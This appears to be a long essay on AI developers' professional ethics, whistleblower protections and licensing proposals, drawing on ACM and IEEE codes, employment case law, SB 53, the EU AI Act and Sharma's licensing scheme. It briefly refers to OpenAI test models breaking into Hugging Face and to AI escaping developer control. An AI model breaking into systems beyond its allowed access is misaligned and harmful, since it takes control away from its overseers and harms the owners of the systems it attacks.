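Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is a fellow of the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering. In a joint statement of ethical principles, the academy and the Engineering Council, which regulates the profession in the UK, ask engineers to put people's health and safety first and to draw attention to hazards. This is close to the American paramountcy clause. But the statement is guidance for engineers in general, and it isn't obvious that the academy could discipline a fellow for ignoring it.

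Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do not appear to have any IEEE or ACM honour. Either could still be an ordinary member, because societies announce who wins their prizes but not who their members are.

### A complaint to ACM

Suppose an ACM member at an AI company hides test results showing that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and a colleague wants ACM to act. Under the procedure that ACM had in August 2022, the case would have gone roughly as follows:

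1. The colleague files a complaint that identifies the parts of the code at issue, normally within 180 days of the violation. The chair of ACM's ethics committee can accept a later complaint or start one without waiting for anybody to complain.
2. The chair decides whether ACM will pursue the complaint, and can decline at their "sole discretion".
3. ACM staff or committee members carry out a preliminary inquiry, in which they can interview witnesses, read documents and consult experts. ACM tries to finish this within six months.
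4. The chair consults ACM's chief executive, decides whether the member violated the code and recommends a penalty.
5. If the member contests this, ACM's Council, its governing body, holds a closed hearing. Three-fourths of all Council members must agree that a violation probably occurred and that it justifies the penalty. ACM may instead offer a hearing before three Council members drawn at random, two of whom must agree.

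The penalties included expulsion, suspension, counselling, community service, and bans on publishing or attending conferences. SIGCHI says ACM can also take away an advanced membership grade, such as fellow, and bar someone from its awards for life.

Parts of this procedure are out of date. According to the ethics committee's annual report, ACM finished updating its enforcement policy in March 2024. An appeals committee now decides appeals, which used to go to ACM's president. The 180-day limit and the three-fourths vote may have changed too.

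The 2022 rules would have worked poorly for complaints about a hidden danger. The colleague might not learn of the test results until a year after the executive hid them. The colleague could argue that silence is a continuing violation, which seems reasonable, but the chair would not have to agree. The chair and chief executive could also decline any complaint in which another organisation had "a more substantial interest", or that was the subject of legal action or a government investigation. A serious accusation against an AI company would probably meet at least one of those conditions.

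ACM expected everyone involved in a complaint to keep the proceedings confidential, and treated a breach as a possible violation of its code. A person who complained that an executive was keeping a danger secret would therefore have had to keep the complaint secret. Confidentiality is reasonable in most cases, since a false accusation can ruin a career. The rule covered only the proceedings, so the complainant could still have told a regulator about the test results.

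### A complaint to IEEE

IEEE's bylaw on misconduct, I-110, would suit such a case better. Anyone, including people outside IEEE, can file a complaint within five years of the act, or of discovering it if they could not reasonably have found out sooner. The complaint must show a "material" violation of the code or other serious misconduct.

If IEEE's ethics committee takes the case forward, the president appoints a hearing board, with the agreement of the board of directors. A finding against the member requires the votes of two-thirds of the hearing board, and two-thirds of the directors present must then uphold the finding and any penalty. The directors can reduce the recommended penalty but cannot increase it.

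The possible penalties are a letter of censure, suspension, expulsion and, for senior members and fellows, loss of that grade. The directors decide whether to tell the membership.

The same bylaw allows IEEE to support engineers who risk their livelihood by following the code, for example by publishing findings in their favour or filing a court brief on the ethical issue. This might do more for public safety than the power to expel members. A public statement of support from IEEE could help an AI researcher facing dismissal for reporting a danger, while losing a membership might matter little to the executive who dismisses them. But the bylaw lets the board decide whether to offer support.

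### What societies have punished

ACM has over 100,000 members but rarely investigates anyone under its code of ethics. Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that ACM received five to ten complaints a year under the code, and that two to five of these were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM received about 100 complaints a year under its rules on publications.

Those complaints mostly concern academic misconduct. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports 82 new claims in the 2025 financial year, including 62 about authorship or plagiarism, 14 about peer review (researchers judging one another's papers), and three about falsified research or similar misconduct.

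The best-documented expulsion also arose from peer review. In June 2019 people in computer architecture, the field that designs processors, asked ACM and IEEE to look into rumours about a leading conference. ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) reports that ACM's staff and a committee of conference leaders each looked for evidence and found none. In January 2020 an anonymous blogger posted confidential material from the conference's review system. ACM then hired lawyers and forensic experts, who spent over 800 hours gathering evidence, interviewing people and examining devices.

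They found that Tao Li, a professor at the University of Florida, had passed reviewers' names and scores to his student and arranged for reviewers to post comments that the student had written. When the student worried that the paper's results were wrong, Li coerced him into publishing it anyway. ACM's Council voted unanimously in June 2021 to revoke Li's membership, and ACM banned him from publishing in its journals and conference proceedings until 2036, according to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM. ACM also punished other people involved but did not name them.

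Li overrode his student's concern that the work was unsound, which is the closest the case comes to the duties discussed here. But this harmed the scientific record and put nobody outside the field in danger.

There seems to be no published case of ACM or IEEE punishing a member for failing to disclose a danger to the public. This doesn't prove that it has never happened, since a society could have reprimanded someone confidentially. But a society that expelled a member for hiding a deadly fault would have had a strong reason to announce it, just as ACM publicised Li's expulsion to deter others.

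The Li case also suggests why such punishments would be hard to impose. ACM and IEEE sponsored the conference themselves, yet they found nothing until someone leaked the evidence. They would have much less access to an AI company's test results, and no power to make the company hand them over. In June 2024, only four of the 21 volunteers on ACM's ethics committee came from industry, as far as its chair knew.

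Money and legal risk also affect how societies discipline members. ACM spent more than $125,000 on legal and investigative fees in the second half of 2022, according to Communications of the ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023). When ACM considered sharing its findings of misconduct more widely, its lawyers warned of a "significant" risk of defamation claims. An AI executive could afford to fight a case far longer than a professor could.

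### The Royal Society and Elon Musk

A dispute at the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, is the closest thing to a test of whether a learned society will apply its code to the head of an AI company. The society elected Musk a fellow in 2018. In August 2024, after he posted inflammatory comments about riots in England, 74 fellows wrote to the society with concerns about his conduct. The society took legal advice and concluded that he had not broken its code of conduct. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, resigned her fellowship in protest that November.

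The pressure grew in February 2025, when Musk was helping the Trump administration cut federal spending, including on science. Stephen Curry, a biologist who was not a fellow, wrote an open letter criticising the society's inaction, and more than 3,000 people signed it. Hinton, a fellow, called for Musk's expulsion. Musk replied that only "craven, insecure fools" cared about awards and memberships. The fellows met in March to discuss the matter, and the society then decided not to start disciplinary proceedings. Its president, Adrian Smith, thought passing judgment on fellows' political views could do more harm than good.

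None of these complaints was about AI safety, so the dispute is weak evidence of what the Royal Society would do if a fellow hid a dangerous test result. Smith's reason would not apply in that case, because a test result is not a political opinion. IEEE's disclosure clause is also more specific than a general conduct rule, so violations should be easier to identify.

But the Musk case was easy in another respect, because the evidence was largely public posts and actions, and thousands of scientists were demanding a response. A society that hesitates in those conditions seems unlikely to act against a chief executive over secret documents it cannot obtain.

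### Leaving the society

A member can resign to avoid discipline. Under IEEE's bylaws, a member "in good standing" can resign by writing to the secretary, and good standing means only that the member is not suspended. The bylaws on resignation and misconduct don't require a member to stay until IEEE has dealt with a complaint. Rejoining is also easier after resigning than after being expelled. A former member who resigned needs a committee's approval and has to pay the dues, while an expelled member needs the approval of two-thirds of the directors present.

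Most members can also leave by not paying their dues, because IEEE automatically ends a membership if the dues are still unpaid on 1 March. Honorary members pay no dues, so Huang and Musk would have to resign in writing, and the code applies to them until they do.

Even after a member resigns, ACM could probably keep them out of its journals and conferences. But a chief executive who doesn't publish would lose almost nothing by leaving ACM, unlike an engineer who gives up a licence. Resigning from ACM during a scandal might look like an admission of guilt, but if the complaint was confidential, the public might never learn of it.

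## What employment and whistleblower law does for AI staff who speak

A chief executive can leave ACM with almost no consequences, but a researcher who follows its code and reports a danger may lose their job. The Constitution offers that researcher little protection from a private employer. Mats Järlström could defeat Oregon's engineering board on free-speech grounds because the board was part of the state. AI staff who speak up therefore depend on employment law, which in most of the United States lets an employer fire almost anyone.

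### Dismissals that offend public policy

Most American employees work "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time, with or without a reason. Courts in many states make an exception for firings that violate public policy. In 1959, for example, a California court let a man sue the union that had fired him for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. An AI company's head of policy fired for refusing to mislead legislators could make much the same claim.

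Claims that rest on a professional code are harder to win. The leading case is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980). Grace Pierce was the only physician on a team developing a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and the elderly. The medicine contained saccharin, whose safety scientists disputed. The team had agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States but then went ahead with it, apparently because the marketing division wanted it to. A version with less saccharin might have been three months away. Pierce said the Hippocratic oath forbade her to continue. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned. The court assumed for the sake of argument that Ortho had dismissed her over the dispute.

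The court agreed with Pierce in principle, holding that professionals must follow "the recognized codes of ethics of their professions", that a code can sometimes express public policy, and that an employer may not fire someone for refusing to violate a clear mandate of that kind. But she lost because the court found the oath's promise to do no harm too general to rule out research that could not reach patients without Food and Drug Administration approval. Pierce had also said only that saccharin was controversial, not dangerous. The majority predicted "chaos" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued, a worry similar to Florman's about engineers. The dissenting judge thought that more detailed medical codes, such as the Declaration of Helsinki on human experiments, were clear enough for her case to go to trial.

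An accountant did better in the Supreme Court of Colorado's *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996). Diana Mariani had complained about her employer's bookkeeping. She also objected when her supervisors rewrote her account of a proposed merger before it went to the company's directors and then to the state's insurance regulator. The company fired her, citing a restructuring. She relied on a rule that accountants must not "knowingly misrepresent facts" or subordinate their judgment to others. (Jerald Mason asked Robert Lund to do something much like subordinating his judgment.) The court accepted the rule as public policy and ordered a new trial.

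The court also limited which rules count. A rule must serve the public and not just the profession, concern more than technicalities, and be clear about what it requires or forbids. Courts must then weigh the public's interest in the rule against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions. The rule Mariani relied on came from a state licensing board, and the court relied partly on the legislature's own statement of why it regulated accountants.

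New Jersey's court returned to the subject in *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014). James Hitesman, a nurse, thought an infection was spreading through the nursing home where he worked. He emailed his managers, telephoned three government health bodies under a false name, and then gave partly redacted records to a television reporter. The home fired him. He sued under the state's whistleblower statute, citing the American nurses' code of ethics, and a jury found in his favour but awarded no damages. The court threw out the verdict because the nurses' code set no standard for how a nursing home should control infectious disease.

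Courts in some other states are stricter still and accept only criminal law as a source of public policy, according to the law review article *Preventing the Professional's Impossible Choice*.

### Whether an AI researcher could rely on the IEEE or ACM code

Both codes plainly serve the public, so they would meet Colorado's first condition. They would have difficulty meeting the requirement for a clear instruction. IEEE's promise to disclose dangers doesn't specify whom to tell, and a company's lawyers would surely quote ACM's warning that its code "is not an algorithm". Both codes set duties for individuals but no standards for an AI company, and Hitesman's claim failed for the same reason. The codes also come from private societies, whereas the state backed the rule in Mariani's case.

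A researcher who had joined IEEE or ACM would have a somewhat better case than one who had not, because he could show that he had the duty before the dispute began. A non-member would have to persuade a judge that AI developers are a profession and that the IEEE or ACM code is their recognised code. Staff outside the technical teams would probably have a weaker case. In 1974 Pennsylvania's supreme court rejected the claim of a steel salesman whose employer had fired him after he warned that a product was dangerous, partly because he was not qualified to judge its safety.

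What the researcher refused to do may matter more than his membership. A researcher who refuses to alter test results that her company is about to send to a government agency is in nearly the same position as Mariani, and the laws against false statements would help her too. One who refuses to keep training a model because he puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% looks much more like Pierce. His managers can say that experts disagree, so a court would probably side with the company however clear the code was.

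California, where most of the leading companies are based, gives private codes little weight. Its supreme court requires the policy to come from a constitution, a statute or, since a 1998 case about aircraft parts, a regulation. IEEE once asked a California court to adopt a more generous rule.

### The BART engineers

In the early 1970s, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) was building a railway around San Francisco with computer-controlled trains. Three of its engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, thought nobody was testing the control system properly. When their managers did not act, the engineers took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors.

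According to Friedlander's *Three Engineers vs BART*, Hjortsvang later described this as a last attempt to get the management's attention, and thought the worst outcome would be for Helix to go public. Helix did go public, and most of the board sided with the managers. On 2 March 1972 the general manager fired all three engineers, accusing them of disloyalty.

That October, a few weeks after the railway opened, a train ran through a station and hit the barrier at the end of the track. A short-circuited transistor had garbled a speed command, so the train accelerated when it should have slowed, according to a chronology by IEICE, a Japanese engineering institute. Several passengers were hurt, but nobody died. The accident supported the engineers' general complaint about the control system, though it doesn't show that they had foreseen this fault.

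A local chapter of the California Society of Professional Engineers had raised the same concerns about BART. In November the society's state leadership accused the chapter of unethical conduct, because the society's code forbade members to criticise other engineers. The leadership later withdrew the accusation and commended the chapter. The rule against criticising other engineers illustrates why the New Jersey court would not accept a code that serves only a profession's own interests.

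The three engineers sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 IEEE filed an amicus curiae brief, an argument to the court from an outsider to the case. IEEE argued that because engineers' established codes give them a duty to protect the public, their employment contracts include an implied term that they will practise ethically. Under that argument, an employer who fires an engineer for trying in good faith to protect the public breaks the contract.

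This argument would have been very useful to AI staff, because it does not depend on a licence or a rule made by the state. But an at-will contract does not promise the engineer a job, so a court would have to read the implied term as overriding the employer's freedom to end the contract, which amounts to the public-policy exception.

No court ruled on it. BART settled, reportedly for $75,000, less than a tenth of what the engineers had asked for. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* credits the brief with the settlement but says that it set no precedent. The three engineers later became the first winners of an IEEE award for service in the public interest.

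### IEEE's support after BART

For a while IEEE tried to make such help routine. In September 1976 its committee on the social implications of technology decided to investigate cases of engineers who had suffered for following the code, and to propose more court briefs where they might help. In one such case, New York City fired Virginia Edgerton after she warned that a new computer program could slow the police car dispatch system. IEEE supported her and gave her the same award.

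In the 1990s IEEE also ran an ethics hotline, which members could call for advice before they risked their jobs. Walter Elden, one of the engineers who answered the calls, describes the period in *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*. The hotline was short-lived, and in 2015 Elden was still urging IEEE to restore advice and support to its members (*An Input to the Task Force*). In *Should Exempted Engineers in Industry Be Expected to Protect the Public*, he argues that if the public wants engineers to put its safety first, it should protect them from at-will dismissal.

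He is right that advice matters. A hotline can tell engineers how to report a danger without losing their jobs, while a court brief or an award comes after the job is lost. IEEE's board can still choose to support engineers who report dangers, but an AI researcher deciding whether to speak cannot know whether it will.

### Laws written for AI staff

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has given some AI staff in California whistleblower protections. The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, but other companies have probably qualified since then by training newer models.

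California's AI law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. The law covers a safety researcher, but probably not an engineer who trains models and happens to see an alarming test result.

Covered employees may report violations of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the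 power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee every month and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter. These duties partly fill a gap in the professional codes, because a manager can no longer comply by hearing a concern without passing it on.

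Because the danger must be "specific", a researcher's estimate that AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe within a decade is probably too general to count, while a test showing that an unreleased model can help make a virus probably does count. SB 53 therefore protects staff who share evidence that confidentiality agreements would otherwise forbid them to disclose, but only if they share it with the recipients the law lists.

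The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025, would go further and cover workers in any role. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that it includes former employees and contractors, and that whistleblowers would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. They could report a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. This resembles NSPE's rule for engineers whose judgment is overruled, except that the worker need not have given advice first.

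The bill matters because most existing laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but many of the worst AI risks are not yet illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In their example, it is unclear whether any current federal law would have protected an employee who warned the government that OpenAI's models might break into Hugging Face. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes around December. Neither version had become law by August.

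The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act, starting on 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who learned of the violation through their work. It protects only reports of lawbreaking, but a company that ignored a serious danger might well be breaking the law, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

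| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | AI Act and whistleblower directive (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Staff with safety duties at frontier developers | Current and former employees, and contractors | Anyone who learned of the violation through work |
| What they may report | Specific catastrophic dangers, or violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial danger | Violations of the AI Act |
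| Speaking to the public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected under certain conditions |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not law as of August 2026 | In force since August 2026 |

Only the European rules protect people who go to the press or post online. Usually they must first report the violation to the authorities and wait, normally three months, for proper action. They can skip this step if they reasonably believe that the violation poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The directive gives the example of a risk of irreversible damage, which would cover a permanent loss of control over an AI system. A researcher in Paris or Dublin could rely on these rules, but one in San Francisco probably could not.

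All three laws permit staff to speak but do not require it. SB 53 requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state, but an employee who knows about an incident and keeps quiet does not violate the law. Under state licensing rules, however, an engineer can be punished for staying silent.

### Agreements not to criticise

AI companies have also paid staff not to speak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

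That June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to set up anonymous channels to directors and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after those channels failed.

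Companies met some of these requests. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements and published a policy on raising concerns. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. But a company can rewrite its own policy. In June 2025, restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were still deterring AI workers from talking to the government, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). SB 53 prevents a company from enforcing such a contract against someone who makes a protected report, but not against someone who gives a newspaper interview.

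### Proving why someone lost a job

Even a good law helps only an employee who can show that the warning caused the dismissal. *Judges Versus Engineers* describes an engineer named Monts who protested about building code violations. His employer dismissed him in 1996 for a "negative attitude" and for disrupting staff meetings. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

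OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reported that all three had been posting publicly about AI safety. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its interests.

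Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with outside evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two other advocates for whistleblowers (2026) argue that the dismissals show how little such promises can be relied on. That conclusion may be premature, because outsiders have not seen what the researchers shared. But SB 53 would have given the researchers little protection even if they had been warning METR of a catastrophe, because the recipients it lists do not include private evaluators.

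### The July 2026 letter

Staff can also speak in large groups. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to develop tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later passed 1,300. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) reported that the signers included vice presidents at Meta and Google.

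None of the AI whistleblower laws clearly protects a public letter like this one, though California also forbids employers to control their employees' political activity, which might cover a petition to the government. The signers' numbers probably protected them better than any statute, since OpenAI could dismiss three researchers in a day, but no AI company could easily replace hundreds of its technical staff. But a letter with more than a thousand signatures can only state an opinion that all the signers share, so a signer who has seen a frightening test result still has to decide alone whether to report it.

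## Proposals to license AI engineers, and whether codes change conduct

An AI company can fire a researcher who refuses dangerous work and give the work to someone else. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) write that developers have asked them at conferences whether to risk their jobs by refusing work they consider unethical, such as building hiring software that discriminates against minorities. Society would be better off if every developer refused, but each risks too much by doing so. Strümke and her co-authors want to make AI development a profession with a binding code, like medicine. A developer who refused could then expect any replacement to refuse too.

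Strümke and colleagues' argument, like Michael Davis's about engineers, works only if people follow the code. They also exaggerate how well a code protects doctors, who they think can refuse unethical work without fear of repercussions. Grace Pierce, a doctor, cited the Hippocratic oath in her case against Ortho and lost. A code would protect developers better if the law backed it.

### Sharma's proposal

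In 2025 Chinmayi Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposed making AI engineering a licensed profession. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would have the profession work roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who builds commercial AI products needs a licence, preferably from a federal board. Applicants have to complete approved training and show that they are competent.
2. The profession writes detailed technical and ethical standards for each area in which people use AI. Sharma's model is psychiatry's manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years. She calls ACM's code "threadbare" by comparison.
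3. Engineers owe a duty of care to people their systems might harm, including people who have no contract with them or their company.
4. Those people can sue an engineer for malpractice if the engineer's work falls below the profession's accepted practice.
5. The profession investigates complaints against its own members and can fine them, suspend them or take away their licences.

One of Sharma's examples is the rush to build AI tools for hospitals during the Covid pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of them, some within four weeks, and reviewers found basic errors in the training and testing. Under her scheme, an engineer could refuse to release such a tool because releasing it would be malpractice. The employer would probably be paying for the engineer's malpractice insurance, so it would have a financial reason to listen.

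She also borrows the rule from the Hyatt Regency case that whoever seals a structural design is responsible for all of it. Whoever gave final approval to an AI product would likewise be responsible for everything from choosing the training data to red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

The licence would not cover research laboratories or open-source projects. Sharma compares people doing this work to doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory and so are not practising medicine. The exemption is reasonable for a university group working on small models, but it leaves a serious gap for catastrophic risk. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and a company could describe much of its most dangerous work as research. Sharma also warns that people might adapt open-source models to create biological weapons. She suggests that the profession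 could forbid its members to release highly capable models openly, but that rule wouldn't bind anyone who didn't need a licence.

Sharma's article was mostly about harms such as misinformation and racial bias, and treated rogue AI as a long-term possibility. Interviewed for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), she admitted that she "did not really expect it to be this soon". She still wants a licensed profession, partly because it would let engineers object to an order without resigning. But she called it "not a quick fix", since professions also need a culture, which develops as people meet and share what they know. She thinks slowing AI down is important too, but doubts the United States will do it unless rival countries agree to do the same.

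### Who decides what counts as careful

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care and can find a whole industry's habits too lax, whereas a malpractice jury decides only whether the defendant followed practices that the profession accepts. In *AI Malpractice*, Bryan Choi (2024) argues that the law should defer to an occupation's own standards only if the work depends on judgment because the science is uncertain, some bad outcomes are unavoidable even when people do the work well, and society needs the service anyway.

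Choi thinks AI development meets the first two conditions for now. Developers choose many of a model's initial settings by trial and error, and any model will sometimes be wrong. He doubts it meets the third, because in 2024 people could still manage without AI much more easily than without doctors. That condition is easier to meet now. He also expects AI work to become more standardised, which would make it easier for a jury to judge. He asks why the law should trust AI developers to govern themselves when many of the field's leaders think self-governance cannot work.

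For now, Choi prefers strict liability, under which whoever creates a risk pays for the harm even if nobody was careless. American law applied it to early aviation.

Sharma takes Choi to be objecting that AI is too young to have agreed standards, and replies that this is why it should become a profession. But Choi sees unsettled science as a reason for a professional standard. They disagree more about whether licensing must come first. Sharma thinks courts will not apply the professional standard to AI engineers until those engineers need licences, while Choi thinks licences and codes are neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Sharma is probably right about how courts behave. *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that courts have consistently declined to treat software developers as professionals.

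A professional standard could backfire while AI companies are racing one another. Suppose every company tests new models for two weeks before release, and that is far too short. An engineer who does the same has followed accepted practice, so a malpractice suit would probably fail. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that AI developers may face much more liability under the ordinary standard than under a professional one. Sharma would answer that the profession should write a stricter rule, but the people writing it would mostly work for the companies that are racing. Strict liability avoids this problem, although no company could pay for a catastrophe.

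### Whether medicine is the right model

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance was misleading because AI development lacks four things that make medical ethics work:

- Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interests. AI developers have no patient, and their companies' main duty is to shareholders.
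- Medicine has centuries of experience of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields, and nobody has given a comparably rich account of what a good one does.
- Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and reviews of difficult cases. AI has only vague words like "fairness", which people interpret in conflicting ways.
- Doctors answer to courts and licensing boards. AI developers have no equally strong system.

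The lack of patients may be the least important difference between AI development and medicine. Engineers don't have patients either, but their codes require those working for a lift manufacturer to put passengers first, even though the company has shareholders. The lack of detailed standards like those for lifts is a bigger obstacle for AI developers.

Sharma reasonably replies that medicine once lacked most of these things too. In the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and some surgeons who dropped an instrument kept using it without sterilising it again. A wave of malpractice suits pushed doctors to raise their standards, and licences and better training followed. So AI's lack of these things today isn't a decisive objection, since becoming a profession is supposed to produce them.

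But medicine improved over many decades, often after terrible failures. As Mittelstadt points out, the Nuremberg Code on human experiments followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors, and American rules on research followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. The AI field would have to learn from near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because no one could learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Sharma proposes that AI engineers share information about incidents across companies, as airlines do.

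Licensing could also start with a narrower group. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, reports Mittelstadt's suggestion of licensing only the developers of riskier or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Hadley doubts that licensing AI developers would work at all, partly because so few people took the software engineering exam. Of the nine policies she compared, she expected audits before release and accountability afterwards to do the most good but to be the hardest to get adopted.

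### The fear of a closed guild

Professions also use licences to keep out competitors. Sharma concedes that some American licensing rules make little sense. On average, cosmetologists need ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She also concedes that medical boards, which lack money and staff, tolerate a good deal of poor care.

As remedies, Sharma suggests that people who don't practise AI engineering could make up at least half of the board, and that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards. She also cites a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that state licensing boards controlled by practitioners can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises them, though that case was about state boards and she wants a federal one.

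Sharma thinks licences would weaken the largest companies, because engineers could take their credentials elsewhere and start rivals. This seems optimistic for the most advanced AI, where a new company needs enormous computing power as well as a licence. Large companies could also afford to train and insure their staff more easily than small ones. Someone worried about catastrophe might not mind if fewer companies could build powerful models, but that would be a poor result if those companies also wrote the rules.

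### Making a named executive responsible

Sharma deliberately focuses on the engineers who build AI products rather than on their companies. A chief executive who never trains a model would therefore not need a licence. She could leave final approval to a licensed engineer and replace him if he refused. The scheme would still offer some protection, because his replacement would also risk losing a licence, but it would not penalise the executive. Hadley quotes Mittelstadt's view that developers "will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them".

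Other industries have several ways of making a particular person answer for safety.

In engineering, that person is the licensed engineer in responsible charge. At an AI company, this engineer would seal the assessment of each new model, and the chief executive would not sign anything unless she was that engineer. If the chief executive overruled the engineer and released a dangerous model, only the engineer would have to notify an outside authority.

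American airlines must name an accountable executive, who must have final authority over operations and control the money and staff. The Federal Aviation Administration extended this rule to some aircraft manufacturers in 2024. The executive signs the company's safety policy, which must include a way for employees to report hazards. The executive must also review safety performance and act if it is poor. The executive can delegate the work but not the responsibility, and does not need an engineering degree. Under a similar rule, the head of an AI company would sign a safety policy, perhaps listing the test results that would stop a release. She would have to show the regulator the company's safety records, but might not have to tell it how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

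Britain's senior managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016, comes closest to a duty to disclose. Regulators must approve a bank's chief executive and other senior managers, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Senior managers must also disclose anything of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice", even if nobody asks.

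Regulators have used these powers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as whistleblowing. In 2023 they fined a former chief information officer of TSB about £80,000 over a botched move to a new computer system. Fines of this size would hardly trouble the head of a leading AI company, but a ban from senior posts would, and regulators can impose those too.

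In 2024, after the Post Office scandal, the British Computer Society, the UK's professional body for computing, proposed a scheme closer to Sharma's. Courts had convicted hundreds of innocent people who ran local post offices, partly on evidence from faulty accounting software. The society called for everyone in a high-stakes technology role, especially in AI, to be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics. It also wanted company leaders held accountable for how they use AI. But registration is for technologists, so a chief executive might not have to register.

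| Scheme | Who answers for safety | What an AI chief executive would sign | What she would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible charge | A licensed engineer | Nothing, unless she is that engineer | Nothing, though the engineer must report being overruled |
| Accountable executive (US aviation) | The person with final authority | The company's safety policy | Safety records, to the regulator |
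| Senior managers regime (UK finance) | Each senior manager | A statement of her responsibilities | Anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know |
| British Computer Society's proposal | Each registered technologist | A registration, if her role counts as technical | Whatever the register's standards require |

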